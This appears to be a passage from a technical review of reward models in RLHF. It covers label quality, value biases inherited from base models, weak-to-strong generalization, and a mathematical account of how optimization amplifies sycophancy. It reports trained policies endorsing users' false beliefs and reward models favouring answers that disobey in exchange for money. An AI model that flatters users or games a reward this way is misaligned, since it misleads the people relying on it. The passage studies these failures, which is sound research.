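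Only scientists rated these hypotheses, so the low scores do not show that the general models follow the crowd. The models might have predicted crowd ratings just as poorly. The scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and more feasible but less novel, so a general score that tracks one of these judgments may predict another poorly.

For comparison, Bao and colleagues ranked pairs of submissions to the same conference twice, using one reviewer's score for each paper the first time and another reviewer's the second. The two rankings agreed 61% of the time. Their reward models exceed this figure. But in each ranking, different people scored the two papers, and judging whole papers is a different task from judging hypotheses, so the figure is only a rough guide to how consistent experts are.

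The ratings also show why an expert's choice is not automatically a gold label for quality. Authors were more willing to adopt ideas close to their own. Senior scientists were less willing than others to adopt ideas from AI, although their ratings of the ideas' quality did not show the same difference. An expert may reject an idea for reasons unrelated to its merit, and if many experts do so, their labels contain systematic error, as a crowd's do.

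Experts are most useful as a standard when they know something that decides the question, as with window glass. On matters of taste, they may be just another group of people. Among the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, length played a part in 38% and errors in 14%. A graduate degree is little help in deciding how long an answer about necklaces should be. Stiennon and colleagues thought their own method of treating researchers' labels as the gold standard was probably wrong for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and they wanted the affected groups to help define good behaviour.

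Even checks on rater quality can build in a standard of this kind. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose mixing in questions with nearly certain answers and paying a bonus to raters who do well on them. In one version of their model, a careless rater sometimes labels at random, and a careful one follows the ideal choice probabilities. The check catches raters who aren't trying, but it would miss a mistake that careful raters share, because that mistake would already be part of the ideal probabilities. The questions are also chosen partly with a reward model, so a rater who avoids one of the reward model's errors could in principle lose the bonus.

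### Labels checked for correctness

Another approach is to use pairs in which one answer is demonstrably wrong, so that nobody has to decide which group to trust. Stiennon and colleagues did this on a small scale by editing summaries so that the wrong person did or said things. Their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But when one summary was just the post's title and the other was the title written twice, it preferred the single title only 58.4% of the time, though few raters would find that comparison hard.

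Benchmarks now contain thousands of such pairs. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) assembled 5,211 for *Multimodal RewardBench*, using questions that include an image. For college-level questions with known answers, they sampled ten responses from one model and kept one correct and one incorrect response. Taking both from the same model reduces the chance that a reward model can identify the correct response by its style. This matters because reward models tend to score text from their own base model higher than other reward models do (*RewardBench 2*, 2025).

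Experts in 30 subjects, paid $250 an hour, read the reasoning in the pairs of responses. Yasunaga and colleagues discarded 40% of these pairs because the experts found flaws in the reasoning, so an automatic check of the final answer would have let many bad examples through. For open-ended questions, three raters judged whether each response was correct and which was better. The benchmark separates pairs in which one response is correct and the other wrong from pairs in which both are correct or both are wrong. Accuracy on the first kind gives some indication of how well a model judges quality, and accuracy on the second gives some indication of how well it predicts preference.

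Yasunaga and colleagues tested LLM judges rather than classic reward models. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right on 72% of pairs, but both models date from 2024, so the figure is out of date. The score also depends on how the pairs were selected. For open-ended questions, they excluded pairs on which all three experts gave different verdicts or most saw no difference. The remaining labels are more reliable than those in a typical preference dataset, but the pairs are probably clearer too.

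In law, an answer can be fluent and sound helpful but have no source to support it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer. Four language models answered the questions using ten retrieved passages, which did not always include the one needed. Another language model then labelled each answer for support from the passages, agreement with the reference answer and completeness. If the passages did not contain the answer, a response that declined to give one counted as better.

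No lawyer compared the answers, so the accuracy of these labels depends on the reference answers and the language model that did the labelling. When Franzone and colleagues repeated the labelling with other language models, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and only 1.2% reversed. Random error is therefore unlikely to be a large problem, but the language models could still make the same legal errors.

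The reward models in this study are language models that score an answer by the probability they assign to it. Before further training, most of them did little better than chance on a general benchmark of this type and tended to favour short answers. Training on suitable preference pairs raised accuracy on the legal benchmark by up to 25.6 percentage points, and worked best when the researchers had balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Without that balance, a model could do well on pairs with correct labels by learning whether longer or shorter answers were usually preferred.

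*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a check on 50 RewardBench pairs drawn from those that ten strong reward models most often got wrong. The majority choice of three senior PhD students in language processing matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time. The labels on these pairs were therefore mostly right, and people with the right background could see the reward models' mistakes.

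### What high accuracy on such pairs means

A reward model can score high on checked pairs either by tracking quality or by predicting what raters approve of, and the score alone doesn't show which. Suppose that most crowd raters would choose the right answer on 95% of a benchmark's pairs. A reward model that always matched the crowd's majority would score 95%, and so would one that judged quality directly and made random errors on 5% of pairs. On the pairs the crowd gets wrong, the first model would always be wrong, while the second would be right 95% of the time. Those pairs make up only 5% of the benchmark, and identifying them requires crowd labels.

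A reward model's score is more informative when the crowd does worse. Suppose the crowd's majority is right on 75% of pairs and a reward model on 90%. The model must then be right on at least 60% of the pairs the crowd gets wrong, because the pairs the crowd gets right can account for at most 75 of the model's 90 percentage points. A model that simply predicted the majority would get all of the crowd's wrong pairs wrong too.

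Reward models should be compared with the majority of crowd raters, not with individual raters. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) observes, citing earlier work, that reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases. This is good evidence that they are useful, but a perfect predictor of approval could do the same. For example, a benchmark might have 80% ordinary pairs, which each rater judges correctly 85% of the time, and 20% pairs involving popular myths, which each rater judges correctly 30% of the time. A single rater would be right on 74% of pairs. A reward model that always follows the majority would get every ordinary pair right and every myth wrong, so it would score 80%, 6 points above the average rater.

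Skill at spotting correct answers seems partly separate from skill at predicting what people like. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compares seven reward models on RewardBench 2, whose tasks it describes as correctness-oriented, and on subjective everyday questions. Their accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2 but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the subjective questions. Two models 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 were nearly identical on the subjective questions. Because people's tastes differ, no single score can predict them all, and this limit may hide some real differences between the models. Even so, the better models' gains on RewardBench 2 did not make them better at predicting everyday approval.

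The legal pairs with missing evidence are a promising place to look for conflicts between agreeing with experts and agreeing with crowd raters. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowd raters marked refusals down more than factual errors. A crowd rater who has not studied the retrieved passages may well prefer a confident ruling to an admission that the passages don't contain one, while the benchmark's label favours the admission. Adding crowd labels to those pairs would show how often they conflict with the benchmark's labels, and which a given reward model matches when they do.

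## How much of a reward model's judgment comes from pretraining and how much from labels

A base model has trained on far more text than any preference dataset contains, and that text includes both physics textbooks and repetitions of the myth that window glass slowly flows. Preference training then adjusts the network on thousands or hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers. When the resulting reward model scores one answer above another, the preference may come from the raters, the earlier text, or both.

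### Teaching a standard or selecting one

The raters' labels might teach the reward model what makes an answer good, while the base model contributes the ability to understand the answer. Alternatively, the base model may already represent many standards for judging answers, such as whether an answer is true, whether most readers would believe it and whether it is polite. The labels would then only select among these or weight them.

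| What changes | If labels teach the standard | If labels select a standard |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Judgments stay similar, though a more capable model makes fewer mistakes | Judgments differ wherever the labels fit more than one standard |
| The labels | Judgments follow the new labels | Judgments change only if the new labels favour a different standard |
| The number of labels | Accuracy rises gradually, and differences between base models fade | Accuracy rises quickly and levels off, and differences fade only if the new pairs bear on them |

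The Bradley–Terry loss allows both pretraining and labels to shape a reward model's judgment. If a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the slope of the loss for each weight is the predicted share of raters who prefer the first answer minus the actual share, multiplied by the first answer's value on that feature minus the second's. A pair of equally polite answers therefore has no effect on the weight for politeness. In a real network the features overlap, so how a label on one subject affects scores on another depends on the base model. For example, a label that favours a warm, patient explanation may also raise the score of the word "love" if the base model represents the two similarly.

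Results described earlier show the influence of both pretraining and labels. Training on Anthropic's preference data turned one model's penalty for harmless text into a bonus. However, three Skywork reward models from the same training pipeline differed widely in how often they sided with a user's wrong suggestion.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the base model's influence on how reward models score responses to questions with no right answer. They used exhaustive token search, a method from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. They gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. This search is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token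 answer.

Two of the reward models in the earlier paper were trained by the same developer on the same preference data, but one was based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

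In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They gave each model 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They measured the values behind the answers with dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One dictionary lists words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship).

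When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks were normally distributed, a rank drawn from the family with the higher average would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

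The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which would not happen if the models simply gave certain words high scores whatever the question. The evidence from a second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, is weaker because only the words about care, which Gemma-based models favoured, clearly showed this reversal. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst.

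The Llama-based models favor agency words only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. Size may have contributed to the difference, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion.

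Christian and colleagues then checked two of the base models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, by comparing the probabilities that each assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. They found the same split, with the same reversal for the worst thing, in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the purely pretrained versions, so the split predates any training on preferences.

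They also used the difference between two language models' log probabilities as a reward, weighted to keep very improbable tokens from dominating. On this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. The gap generally grew with model size, which suggests that larger base models would not fix the problem.

### The same pairs, different base models

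Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the same small, instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models and used the Bradley–Terry loss with identical settings. The training sets were a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and four sets from a separate collection, Unified Feedback, with about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs.

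On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest early in training, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly constant. Those 4,000 steps covered about 64,000 pairs, at 16 pairs per step, which is less than one of the two passes through the data.

The two models' scores moved closer together. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". Training both models on labels that reflect the same standard would produce this convergence, but it would not explain why the convergence stopped partway.

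More data reduced the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, and the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

A third base model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, did not follow this pattern. The reward model built on it favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. During training on the Skywork data, its gap from the other two did not narrow and may have widened, and even the largest set of pairs did not close it. The figure of 100,000 pairs therefore applies only to two base models and one pair of values, and other combinations may need more.

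A gap can also persist with much larger datasets. Christian and colleagues examined Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that Yang and others trained on more than 630,000 pairs and released in 2024, and still found a striking difference between agency and communion. Yang's method adds a term to the loss that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which might also preserve the base model's preferences. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation by training otherwise identical models without the extra term, so the cause is uncertain.

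The study's most important limit is that its answers are single words, which leave no room for the accuracy, completeness or relevance that decide most comparisons between real answers. The earlier paper also searched for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens and found qualitatively similar results, but an optimizer constructed those answers and they do not resemble ordinary replies. Christian and colleagues also warn that different models divide text into tokens differently. Their own training runs used only small models and tracked only two values, and they do not know how the preferences pass from the base model to the reward model.

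A typical preference dataset probably contains few pairs where the choice depends on whether love is better than freedom. If so, the labels don't settle the question, and a base model can influence the reward model's judgment without contradicting any rater. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a base model can override raters on questions that thousands of labels do address.

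### Accuracy and the choice of base model

When some answers to a question are better than others, the base model affects how often a reward model picks the better one. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* trained 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench. It also trained each one on numerical ratings of qualities such as correctness. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently among the better alternatives.

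The base models' results on standard tests partly predicted these scores. Results on several tests, including one of adversarial reasoning about language, had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the reward models' scores. Much of the variation among these reward models was therefore present before they trained on the shared dataset.

The steps between pretraining and preference training also affect a reward model's accuracy. The table compares RewardBench accuracy for reward models that were trained on the same preference data but started from three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

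| Starting version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 95.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |

Almost all of the gain from training on example answers before the preference pairs came outside ordinary chat. On safety, the pretrained model scored only 65% after training on the preference pairs, while a model already trained on example answers scored about 85% after training on the same pairs. Further alignment stages after the example answers made a model a slightly worse starting point, by 3% to 5%.

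These results don't show whether labels teach a reward model a new standard or select one it already has from pretraining. A stronger base model might learn the raters' standard more efficiently, or it might already contain a standard close to theirs. The comparison of values is more informative, because general ability would not explain why one model scores freedom higher and another scores love higher.

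A base model can also pass on preferences it learned after pretraining. If it is a chat model that was trained on preference pairs, as the later versions of Tulu 3 were, a reward model built on it could inherit the choices of raters who never saw the new dataset. Reward models built on the same base could also inherit the same preferences. In December 2024, half of the 30 highest-ranked models on RewardBench were built on Llama 3, so a preference inherited from Llama might look like a consensus among separate developers.

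### Reading a reward from a language model

Some researchers argue that a language model already contains a usable reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive one from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an expert was trying to achieve from what the expert did. They assume that the people who wrote the training text chose their words to obtain a high reward, with some randomness. More probable answers must then have higher rewards. For an answer y to a prompt x, they obtain

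r(x, y) = α · log π(y | x) + V(x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the language model assigns to the answer, α reflects how random the experts' choices were, and V(x) depends only on the prompt. When two answers share a prompt, V(x) cancels. The reward therefore ranks them by how probable the language model finds them.

Li and colleagues prove that this reward predicts the experts' preferences well if the language model's log probabilities are close enough to the experts'. If each token's log probability is off by at most ε and answers have H tokens, the predicted probability that experts prefer one answer to another is off by at most αHε/2. This guarantee is weak for long answers. With α = 1, ε = 0.01 and H = 500, the bound is 2.5, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

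The assumption about experts is a bigger problem. People write for many reasons, and a common sentence isn't necessarily a good one. If the myth about window glass appears in a language model's training text more often than its correction does, answer B could be more probable and so receive the higher reward.

In what they describe as initial experiments, Li and colleagues applied the method to an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark was 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preference data. It scored 15 points higher than that model on chat but about 4 points lower on mathematics, 1 on code and 5 on safety. Its accuracy on code was 53%, barely better than guessing. The method needed no preference labels of its own, but the Qwen model may have learned from people's preferences during earlier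 training.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that a base model represents several standards at once. They used pairs of answers written to suit different fields, such as academia and entertainment, and changed only the instruction before each question. With an instruction to answer as an academic, the academic answer received the higher reward 77% of the time. With an instruction suited to entertainment, that fell to 30%, and on entertainment pairs the entertainment answer received the higher reward 72% of the time. The weights were the same throughout, so the instruction alone selected the standard.

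A reward based on probability also needs a rule for length, because each additional token normally lowers the probability of the whole answer. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) uses the average log probability per token instead of the total, which can reverse a ranking. For example, a 100-token answer with an average of −0.5 has a total of −50, and a 50-token answer with an average of −0.8 has a total of −40, so the longer answer scores higher only when the average is used. Neither rule measures the quality of the answer. The legal reward models described earlier scored answers by probability and tended to favour short ones before further training.

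Other methods reduce the need for preference labels by using additional training data. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) learns a reward from example answers, so its standard comes from the people who wrote the examples. *GRAM* (2025) trains a reward model on a large amount of unlabeled data before training it on preference labels. On RewardBench, the model scored 11.0 points higher than an ordinary reward model with the same Llama base model, and 5.1 points higher than one that generates its judgments as text. This suggests that a reward model can learn some of what it needs before it is trained on preference labels.

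### Whether a reward model can go past its raters

Averaging many labels removes raters' random errors, but correcting an error that most raters share requires knowledge from another source, and the base model is an obvious candidate.

In the church window example, a base model may represent both that glass does not flow and that many people believe it does. Across thousands of pairs on other subjects, raters might usually prefer the true answer. If few labels concern window glass, a reward model could apply this general pattern and score the true answer, A, higher, even though most of its raters prefer the false one.

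The labels fit "widely believed" at least as well as "true", so they do little to make a reward model learn truth as its standard. If it does learn truth, that would have to be because the base model represents truth more prominently than popular belief, or in a form that is easier for training to use.

OpenAI researchers studied a similar problem in 2023 by having a small model play the part of the fallible rater. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see what it could achieve. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

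(accuracy with weak labels − accuracy of the small model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the small model)

A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the large model could reach 75% with correct labels, recovering 10% of the gap would make the large model right 61.5% of the time.

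When the teacher was much smaller than the reward model, the reward model's accuracy also often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data, as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a model that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Outperforming the teacher therefore depends partly on not fitting its labels too closely.

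On the language tasks, adding a loss term that rewarded the large model for confidence in its own predictions raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% in the most extreme case. For reward models, additional training on text without preference labels worked best, but most of the gap remained. *GRAM* later developed this approach further.

These experiments can't show that a reward model judges better than human raters, because the "correct" labels for the ChatGPT data were people's choices. A model that recovered the whole gap would be better at predicting those choices, including any mistakes the raters shared. Larger models copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, perhaps because nothing in pretraining had prepared them to imitate a small language model. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to imitate, since pretraining text is full of them.

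*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave theoretical support to the concern about overfitting. It derives limits on how well the strong model can do, which come mainly from the quality of the weak model and from the training objective. The weak model must generalize well and have realistic confidence, and the strong model should not train too long on the weak model's labels. Applied to human raters, this suggests that pretrained knowledge works best as a supplement to fairly good raters and is a poor replacement for them.

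### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could avoid some rater errors by collecting labels only on questions raters can judge reliably, and hoping the reward model generalizes to harder ones. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested this with 69 pairs of a training set and a different test set. They built their main reward model on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model from 2023.

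The reward models often generalized well. One trained on Python programming was right on 84% of pairs about American history. The programming labels contained no history, so the knowledge of history must have come from the base model. After training on easy pattern puzzles, a reward model reached 75% on much harder ones, though the paper reports this figure once as accuracy and once as a share of the accuracy the model could have reached.

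Clymer and colleagues then designed test sets to find out which standard the reward model had learned. They trained it on ordinary instructions and exam questions, and tested it on prompts that asked for one thing but mentioned a reward for doing another. In one simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capital letters, but mentions that anyone who uses capitals would receive $100. The reward model often preferred the disobedient answer. It also preferred answers that repeated common misconceptions or made typical human errors of reasoning.

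The reward model's judgments resembled those of a much simpler rule that picks the answer to which the base model assigns the higher probability. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test pairs but was right on only 66%, and it was more likely to be wrong on pairs that the rule got wrong. This is odd because the new output layer starts with random weights and has no built-in preference for probable text. If a developer had reversed all the labels, the reward model would have learned to score the opposite answers higher.

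Clymer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.2 between how well the rule worked on the training data and how often the reward model later made the same mistakes as the rule. This gives little support to the idea that the reward model learned the rule because it worked on that data. They suggested instead that training more easily picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable character, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

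In most cases, the failures did not come from a lack of ability. When Clymer and colleagues trained the reward model on at most 650 examples of the kind used in the test, it usually became almost perfectly accurate. So few examples could hardly have taught it everything it needed, though the researchers allow that it may have learned some new skills or exploited accidental cues. More probably, the base model could already recognise the right answers, but training on the original labels had led the reward model to apply a different standard that fitted those labels just as well.

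Better ways of selecting the standard helped a little. Clymer and colleagues tried methods that search inside the network for a direction separating good answers from bad ones. On the 15 hardest combinations, the best of these beat the rule based on surprise by 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and a maximum of about 48%. On six of the 15, it did no better than chance. Larger models generalized better to unfamiliar subjects, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose the wrong standard.

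### Values that no rater expressed

Knowledge from pretraining can lead a reward model to depart from its raters without correcting them. The preference for disobedience in return for $100 is an example. The training labels rewarded good answers to ordinary requests, and no rater had chosen an answer because it earned its writer money. The money here goes to whoever writes the answer, not to the labeler as in Christiano's bribe example. The preference reflects neither the raters' approval nor the quality of the answer. The reward model seems to have picked up how people in general behave.

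The preferences for love and freedom support the same conclusion, though neither is a mistake. Two reward models trained on identical pairs ranked these words differently, so the difference came from their base models and not from the labels. Developers usually choose a base model for its accuracy, cost or convenience.

Pretraining could make a reward model worse than its raters. If three physicists supplied the only labels on window glass and all chose the true answer, a base model that associates old windows with flowing glass might still lead the reward model to score the false answer higher. Li and colleagues raise a related concern that their own method could reward a language model for errors it had learned from its training text.

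Telling whether a departure from the raters is an improvement therefore requires a gold label that comes from neither pretraining nor the raters' labels. Agreement among reward models with different base models is not a good substitute. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, the Gemma-based and Qwen-based models both leaned towards communion, and base models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, including its myths.

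## How optimization carries a reward model's preferences into the policy

During reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the reward model's scores. A reward model's preference for agreeing with the user therefore has the same effect on training whether it came from raters, a shortcut or pretraining. How much it changes the policy's answers depends on the score gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers, the optimization strength β and how often the starting model already agrees.

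### The ideal trained policy

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the trained policy's probability and r(y) the answer's score. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

average score − (1/β) · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum is the KL divergence from the starting model. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. Many papers use β for the penalty's coefficient instead, which is 1/β here.

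At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. Adding probability to answer y changes the total at the rate

r(y) − (1/β) · (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1)

so this rate must be the same for every answer. Then log(π(y) / π₀(y)) equals β · r(y) plus a constant, and the ideal policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly 1/β times its KL divergence from this policy, so the ideal policy is unique.

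The formula reweights answers that the starting model could already give, so an answer with zero probability under that model stays at zero whatever its score. Real training only approximates the policy the formula gives, because an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization adjusts a network using a limited number of sampled answers.

In the church window example, answer A is true and answer B agrees with the user's false belief. Suppose the starting model gives answers like B 30% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher than answers like A. It would learn this gap if 62% of raters chose B. Optimization at β = 1 multiplies the odds of B by e^0.5, or about 1.6, which raises its share from 30% to 41%. At β = 4 the factor is e², or about 7.4, and the share reaches 76%.

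| Starting share of B | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% | 4% | 15% |

The best-of-N columns assume that every answer like B outscores every answer like A. Best-of-4 therefore returns an answer like B unless all four draws are like A, which happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The resulting 76% matches the ideal policy at β = 4 only by coincidence. If the score gap were 0.01 instead of 0.5, best-of-4 would still give 76%, because it uses only the order of the scores, while the ideal policy at β = 4 would give 31%.

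A policy can agree with users more often than raters choose agreement. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the ideal policy at β = 1 would choose B 62% of the time, as the raters do. At β = 4 it would choose B 88% of the time. The reward model's gap of 0.5 accurately represents the raters' 62% majority, so the increase comes from stronger optimization.

The strength of optimization depends on both β and the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β, so β = 4 can be strong optimization with one reward model and weak with another.

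### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to work out which behaviours become more common. Let g(y) measure a behaviour, for example 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. They prove that

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. Since Z is positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the exponentiated reward.

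The proof starts with the average of g under the ideal policy, which is the starting model's average of g · e^(β·r), divided by Z. Since Z is the starting model's average of e^(β·r), subtracting the starting model's average of g leaves the covariance of g and e^(β·r) under the starting model, divided by Z.

When an answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the change becomes

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

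Here p is the behaviour's starting share, m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among answers that show it, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. In the window example at β = 1, with A scored at 0, m₁ is 1.65, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.19. The change is 0.21 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 0.11, which matches the rise from 30% to 41%.

B's share grows slowly from 1% because the factor p(1 − p) is only 0.01 when p is 1%, compared with 0.21 when p is 30%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model is largely protected if it is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, but this holds only for weak optimization. As β increases, B's share grows at a rate equal to the gap times p(1 − p), where p is now the current share, so growth speeds up until B reaches half of all answers. By β = 10, a behaviour that started at 1% has reached 60%.

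With weak optimization, the direction of change depends only on average scores. If agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, a small increase in β makes agreement more common. Strong optimization gives more weight to the highest scores, and this can reverse the direction. Shapira and colleagues give a general example, which can be adapted to the window question with these numbers:

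- Answers like A always score 1.
- Most answers like B score 0, but one in twenty scores 5, perhaps because it is unusually persuasive.
- The starting model gives an answer like B 30% of the time.

B's average score is 0.25, so the reward model scores the truth higher on average. At β = 0.5, B's share falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. At β = 1 it rises to 57%, and persuasive false answers grow from 1.5% of the starting model's output to about half of the policy's. A developer who checked only the average scores, or who trained briefly and saw agreement fall, would expect B's share to fall at β = 1 too.

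### The same result for best-of-N

For best-of-N, an answer's rank replaces its exponentiated score. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1) if there are no ties. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so best-of-N multiplies the answer's starting probability by N · U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in a behaviour is

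N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Best-of-4 sampling makes an answer of median rank half as likely and an answer at the very top four times as likely. Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely, so best-of-4 raises a 1% behaviour to at most 4%. The KL-penalized policy has no such cap, so a high enough score can multiply an answer's probability by any amount, up to the point where the policy gives nothing else.

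Scoring a bad answer too high does more damage under selection than scoring a good one too low. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this for a reward model that can only accept or reject an answer. Suppose it accepts every good answer and a share α of the bad ones, and that the policy writes good answers with probability p. As N grows, the chance that best-of-N picks a good answer approaches

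p / (p + (1 − p) · α)

If 70% of answers are good and the reward model accepts all of them along with 40% of the bad ones, at most about 85% of the selected answers will be good, however many the developer samples. On a harder question, where only 10% of answers are good, the limit is about 22%. If the reward model instead rejects some good answers but never accepts a bad one, the developer only has to sample more answers.

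This error is common in the models Agrawal and colleagues studied, which score individual steps of mathematical reasoning. One, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 69% of incorrect steps. These models learn from labels on single steps instead of preference pairs, so we can't use this figure to estimate how often an ordinary reward model makes the same mistake. The limit still applies to any accept-or-reject score.

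### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the score gap back to the labels. The gap depends only on comparisons between an answer that endorses the user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each such pair, they take the log odds that a rater chooses the endorsing answer, then average over pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and labels are unlimited, this average equals the gap in average score, so labels that favor the endorsing answers in these pairs produce a reward model that favors them by the same amount.

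Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still score lower on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log odds for the bad answers are so far below zero that the average is about −0.09, which means agreeing answers score slightly lower on average.

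This exception offers little protection in practice because it applies only when β is very small. In the same example, agreement starts to increase once β passes about 0.1, and by β = 1 it has risen from 30% to 37%. The policy stops giving the very bad answers and gives more of the agreeable ones that raters like.

When raters' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model's scores can favour a different side from the labels. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log odds in the labels favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted scores favour correction by 0.07. They prove that the scores favour the same side as the labels if the average log odds are large compared with the model's average error in predicting choices. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is three percentage points, average log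 odds of 0.5 for agreement guarantee that the scores favour agreement by at least 0.17. If the average error is five points, the same log odds do not guarantee that the scores favour agreement.

Raters may favour agreement because they want to be supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person holds the belief the answers address. They did not test this, but votes on Chatbot Arena and ratings from ordinary chatbot users come from the people who wrote the prompts.

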